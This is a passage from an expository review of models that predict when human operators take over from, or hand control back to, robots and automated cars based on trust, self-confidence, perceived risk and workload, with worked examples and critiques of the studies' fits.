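Suppose the search robot's operator rates its capability at 0.9 and her own at 0.6. Dust then covers the robot's camera for three steps, cutting its capability to 0.2, and she notices at once.

| Step | Robot's capability | Her preference for the robot | Who is in control |
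|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 0.9 | 0.30 | Robot |
| **1** | 0.2 | −0.05 | Robot |
| **2** | 0.2 | −0.23 | Robot |
| **3** | 0.2 | −0.31 | Operator |
| **4** | 0.9 | −0.01 | Operator |
| **5** | 0.9 | 0.15 | Operator |
| **6** | 0.9 | 0.22 | Operator |
| **7** | 0.9 | 0.26 | Operator |
| **8** | 0.9 | 0.28 | Robot |

She already trusts the robot less than herself at the first step, but she doesn't take over until the third. She keeps the joystick for four more steps after the camera clears. If she thought the robot was only 0.2 better than her, her preference would never reach +0.27, and she would never hand control back without some random variation.

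She would take over even later if she were slower to notice the dust. Some of the plant's operators heard sounds that reflected what the plant was doing, and others heard meaningless noise. In Gao and Lee's model, operators' beliefs closed half the remaining gap to the truth at each step with the useful sounds, and a tenth of it with the noise. At the slower rate, the search robot's operator would take over at step 18 instead of step 3, if the dust stayed that long. How a robot reports its condition could therefore greatly affect when a person overrides it, even if its driving stayed the same.

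In Gao and Lee's four experimental conditions, the model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in how a group of operators divided their time between manual and automatic control in each trial. Gao and Lee did not use it to predict what an individual operator would do next, and they chose some of its settings by searching for a good fit to the same data.

The model's fit depends mostly on the threshold. In the condition with the best fit, the model accounted for 79% of the variance with a threshold of 0.27, but only 6% with no threshold and 4% with a threshold of 0.7. Removing the inertia of trust and self-confidence, by setting *s* to 1, reduced the fit only to 77%. At least for these operators, knowing how big a gap they will tolerate seems more important than knowing how slowly their trust changes.

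The model also needs the true capabilities of the machine and the operator as inputs. Gao and Lee could work these out from the faults in the experiment, but nobody has such figures in a damaged building.

Perceived risk could enter the model through the threshold, which Gao and Lee say should be higher for risky decisions. A higher threshold would delay people equally in taking over and in handing back control. This prediction fits poorly with the swerving-car experiment, in which drivers took over more often in the risky drive, although they had also seen the car steer badly.

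### Using performance instead of ratings

To do without ratings, Saeidi and Wang (2015), in *Trust and self-confidence based autonomy allocation for robotic systems*, calculated the gap between trust and self-confidence from how well the robot and the person were performing:

*trust − self-confidence = a × robot's performance − b × person's performance*

The weights *a* and *b* are constants. If both are 1, and the robot performs at 0.8 and the person at 0.6, the gap is 0.2 in the robot's favour. If the person improves to 0.9, the gap becomes 0.1 in the person's favour. The scheme switches the level of autonomy to keep the gap between two limits. It also accounts for declines in the robot's performance and for the Yerkes-Dodson law, that people perform best when they are neither under-stimulated nor overloaded.

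Saeidi and Wang report that this scheme could capture how people allocate control. They also designed an algorithm that gradually steers a person towards a better pattern of switching, and tested it in simulations. They developed the approach further in *Incorporating Trust and Self-Confidence Analysis in the Guidance and Control* (2019), where the robot switches between fully manual and fully autonomous modes.

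Performance is an unreliable substitute for self-confidence when people misjudge themselves. Bea, the underconfident operator in the thermal-image example, uses the robot's answers although her own are more often right. With equal weights, Saeidi and Wang's equation would wrongly predict that she uses her own, though that would be the better choice. A robot that had both her ratings and her record could tell her when they pointed to different choices.

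### Hidden trust and self-confidence in an obstacle game

Williams, Yuh and Jain went back to asking people for ratings, but treated the answers as imperfect evidence. They recruited 340 people online to play a game in which they used a mouse to guide a penguin across a screen as quickly as possible without hitting any of six obstacles. Before each of ten rounds, players chose whether to turn on an assistant. After each round, they rated their trust in it and their self-confidence from 0 to 100.

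The assistant only multiplied the player's mouse input by a number between 0.7 and 1.5. A low number could steady someone who overreacted but hinder someone who was already playing well. The number changed after the fifth round, and players never learned what it was. Williams and colleagues wanted the assistant to help some people and hinder others, so that trust would both rise and fall.

Their model treats trust and self-confidence as hidden states, each either high or low, so a player is always in one of four combinations. After each round, it updates the probability of each combination from two observations: whether the player used the assistant, and whether she rated her self-confidence as high or low. The chance of moving from one combination to another depends on how the assistant was set and on whether the player's time and number of collisions had gone up or down. Williams and colleagues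 kept the trust ratings out of the training data so they could use them to check the model's estimates.

In the model, a new player has an 81% chance of high trust and a 39% chance of high self-confidence. If she rates her self-confidence as high, the chance that her trust is high drops to about 42% when she turns the assistant down and rises to about 96% when she uses it.

The model's estimates of how often people used the assistant in each state do not follow the confidence-versus-trust hypothesis:

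| | Low self-confidence | High self-confidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Low trust** | 51% | 10% |
| **High trust** | 50% | 89% |

According to the hypothesis, people with high trust and low self-confidence should have used the assistant most. They used it only half the time, while people with high trust and high self-confidence used it 89% of the time. Perhaps confident players could tell whether the assistant was helping and acted on it, while less confident players were unsure of both the assistant and themselves. This would fit Rittenberg and colleagues' finding that reliability affects trust more in people with higher self-confidence.

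In this table, however, "high trust" is an inferred state, not a high rating. When Williams and colleagues sorted the rounds by players' actual ratings, high trust coincided with high use of the assistant. Among players who reported low trust, those with low self-confidence were 12% more likely to use the assistant than those with high self-confidence, as the hypothesis predicts.

The inferred states are least convincing for people with low self-confidence. They use the assistant about half the time whether their trust is high or low, so their choices provide almost no evidence about their trust. Some of the estimated changes in their trust also look odd. For a player with low trust and low self-confidence whose assistant dampened her mouse input, the estimated chance that her trust will be high next is 99.8%, whether her time and collisions both improved or both got worse.

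Williams and colleagues interpret this as people crediting the assistant with their successes and blaming themselves for their failures. The chess players who blamed themselves after following bad AI suggestions make this believable. But the estimated chances were nearly certain in the same direction after opposite results, which could also mean that there was too little data to estimate them properly.

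### How good is an AUC of 0.72?

Williams and colleagues scored the model's predictions with the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is calculated like AUROC2, except that each pair consists of a round in which someone used the assistant and a round in which someone didn't. The score is the share of pairs in which the model gave the higher probability of use to the round where the person used the assistant, so guessing would again score 0.5.

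Their model scored 0.72. Subtracting each person's self-confidence rating from their trust rating scored only 0.58, which is not much better than guessing.

Even with an AUC of 0.72, a model would give a robot many false alarms if takeovers were rare. Suppose the search operator takes over in 2 of every 100 half-minutes, and the model's scores are normally distributed both before takeovers and at other times. A warning system that caught one of the two takeovers would also give about 20 false warnings, compared with about 38 at an AUC of 0.58. A robot that slowed down at every warning would soon annoy its operator, but the false warnings might be tolerable if the robot only displayed its planned route.

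The comparison between 0.72 and 0.58 also somewhat favours the model. Williams and colleagues calculated the 0.72 on the same 340 players whose data they used to set the model's parameters. They also repeatedly trained the model on half of the players and tested it on the other half, and saw no sign of overfitting, but they don't report an AUC for those tests. Their model also uses what happened in earlier rounds, which a simple subtraction of ratings leaves out. They acknowledge that they can't tell from the scores alone which feature of the model accounts for the improvement. The paper doesn't report the AUC of a rule that people repeat their last choice, which would be a useful comparison.

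The model has 152 parameters. Of these, 144 are the chances of high trust and of high self-confidence for each of the four states, under each of the 18 possible combinations of changes in collisions, changes in time and assistant settings. The 340 players made 3,400 choices, or only about 22 for each parameter, and some combinations must have been much rarer than others. The model also ignores how well people play in absolute terms, so it treats an expert and a beginner who both improve slightly as having had the same experience.

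The results are also hard to apply to robots, because the assistant never took control of the penguin and players could turn it off only between rounds. Declining help for the next round is very different from taking the joystick while a robot is halfway up the stairs.

### Trust, risk and workload in one drive

Jeevanandam and Jain, who like Williams and colleagues work at Purdue University, studied takeovers during a continuous drive. Sixteen people aged 19 to 31 used a simulator with a steering wheel, pedals and three large screens. The automated car could drive the whole route without errors, but the researchers didn't tell the participants that. Drivers could switch the automation on or off at any time once it was available. The route had several construction zones with animated workers, where the car had to merge into the left lane.

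The simulation paused at some intersections so that drivers could rate their trust, their mental workload and "the current risk of an accident" from 0 to 100. The researchers promised them $5 for finishing without an accident or traffic violation, and paid it to everyone.

In the model, each of the three ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, changes according to an equation of the same form:

*next trust = aT × current trust + bT × d + cT*

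*next perceived risk = aR × current perceived risk + bR × d + cR*

*next workload = aW × current workload + bW × d + cW*

Here *d* is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere. The *a* terms set how much of the current level carries over, the *b* terms set the effect of the construction zone, and the *c* terms add a constant amount at each step. The driver uses the automation if at least one of these conditions holds:

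*trust > θT, or perceived risk < θR, or workload > θW*

Each driver has their own thresholds (the θ terms), which makes 12 parameters per person. In an invented run, a driver's equations are:

*next trust = 0.9 × current trust − 0.03 × d + 0.07*

*next perceived risk = 0.8 × current perceived risk + 0.12 × d + 0.04*

*next workload = 0.8 × current workload + 0.06 × d + 0.06*

Her thresholds are 0.65 for trust, 0.5 for perceived risk and 0.8 for workload. She enters a construction zone at the start and leaves it after five steps.

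| Step | Trust | Perceived risk | Workload | Who drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.30 | Car |
| **1** | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.36 | Car |
| **2** | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.41 | Car |
| **3** | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.45 | Car |
| **4** | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.48 | Driver |
| **5** | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.50 | Driver |
| **6** | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.46 | Driver |
| **7** | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.43 | Car |

Her trust is below its threshold from the second step, but she leaves the car in control because she doesn't yet see much danger. She takes over at the fourth step, when her perceived risk rises above 0.5. She hands back control at the seventh because the danger seems to have passed, although her trust is still too low. Someone who looked only at her trust would get the timing of both switches wrong.

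Jeevanandam and Jain fitted the model separately to each driver. For 9 of the 16, its typical error was no more than 0.1 for all three ratings. It matched who was driving more than 80% of the time for 13 of the 16. They also recorded which of the three states crossed its threshold in the fitted model and so changed who was driving:

| What changed who was driving | Drivers | Share of the time the model was right |
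|---|---|---|
| **Trust alone** | 6 | 61% to 89% |
| **Perceived risk alone** | 3 | 59% to 87% |
| **Trust and perceived risk** | 2 | 80% to 81% |
| **Trust and workload** | 1 | 91% |
| **None of them** | 4 | 52% to 100% |

People seem to differ in what makes them take over, which an average across drivers would not show. Perceived risk mattered for five drivers. Workload mattered for only one, probably because drivers had no second task to keep them busy.

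The last row makes the 80% figure less impressive. For two of those four drivers, the model was right 100% of the time without predicting any switches, so they can't have switched. For another, it also predicted no switches and was right 90% of the time, because that driver rarely switched.

A harder test is to fit the model to the first half of a drive and predict the second. Jeevanandam and Jain did this for the seven drivers whose ratings and choices the model had fitted well. The model's predictions were right more than 80% of the time for four drivers, 67% for one, and 41% and 36% for the other two. One failure occurred because the driver's workload ratings hadn't changed during the first half, so the model couldn't learn what affected them. The best evidence that this approach can work is that, for another driver, the model predicted all three takeovers in the second half after seven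 sets of ratings and about five minutes of driving.

In *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* (2026), Jeevanandam and Jain used the same kind of drive with 20 people and tried to predict further ahead. Their new method keeps a range of possible values for trust, perceived risk and workload, rather than a single figure for each. If a driver rates her trust at 70 on a scale that goes up in fives, rounding alone means it could be anywhere from 67.5 to 72.5. If her rating could also be off by 5 points for other reasons, the range is 62.5 to 77.5. Her later ratings and her choices to use the automation or not help narrow the range.

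The researchers predicted who would be driving 15, 30, 45 and 60 seconds later. A minute's notice would give a robot plenty of time to get off a staircase. Their method did better at every interval than a model that made no corrections along the way. It also beat a particle filter, a standard technique that tracks many guesses at once and favours those that best match the observations. The method's advantage was clearer at the longer intervals.

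### Putting self-confidence and perceived risk together

Neither Purdue model includes both self-confidence and perceived risk. In their 2026 paper, Jeevanandam and Jain compare their method with ten earlier ones for estimating people's states of mind. Of these, only the model by Williams and colleagues estimates self-confidence, and it leaves out risk. No other model from 2026 seems to include both.

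Leaving out self-confidence restricts what a model of risk can predict. In the driving model, more perceived risk can only lead a driver to take over. But an operator who thinks the robot drives better than she does has a reason to leave it in control when the stakes rise, as the worked choice under risk showed. Adding self-confidence as a fourth condition wouldn't solve this, because risk would still push everyone in the same direction. A simple alternative is to multiply:

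*preference for the robot = stakes × (trust − self-confidence)*

Suppose one operator's trust is 0.2 above her self-confidence and another's is 0.2 below. At stakes of 1, neither difference passes Gao and Lee's threshold of 0.27, so both operators stay in their current mode. At stakes of 3, their preferences are +0.6 and −0.6, so the first gives control to the robot and the second takes the joystick.

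To test this, researchers would need the same people to rate their trust, self-confidence and perceived risk repeatedly while they could switch control. They would have to ask separately about the risk if the robot continues and the risk if the person takes over. The question "What is the current risk of an accident?" does not distinguish between them. Researchers would also need to vary the danger without changing the robot's reliability, and to include both people who think they are worse than the robot and people who think they are better. Licensed drivers in a car simulator may nearly all think they are better, so people who are new to driving a robot by remote control would be a better choice.

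Some useful data may already exist. After the practice drive, Jeevanandam and Jain's participants rated their ability to do several tasks in the simulator, including getting through a construction zone. The 2025 model doesn't use those ratings. With only 16 participants, a comparison would be preliminary, but it might show whether drivers who doubted themselves were more inclined to leave the car in control around the workers.

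The amount of data needed depends on the model. If Williams and colleagues added perceived risk as a third hidden state and also trained the model on risk ratings, the number of parameters would rise from 152 to about 450, even before they varied the danger. Adding self-confidence to the driving model would take only about four more parameters per person. But estimating those parameters requires seeing people switch, and an eight-minute drive may contain hundreds of seconds of data and only a few takeovers.

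A new operator has no record of takeovers, so a model could start with the parameters of similar people. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (a different Williams), studied 51 people who supervised a group of simulated robots searching for 30 survivors. Supervisors could intervene by widening the robots' formation to speed up the search or narrowing it to make survivors easier to confirm. The researchers modelled trust and interventions from the robots' performance, allowing trust to fall faster than it rises, and grouped people whose trust responded in similar ways. They suggest that a group's parameters may be good enough to monitor a supervisor's trust while asking few questions. Their model leaves out self-confidence and perceived risk, but the same approach could work for a model that included them, if people also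 fall into groups in how they respond to danger and to their own mistakes.
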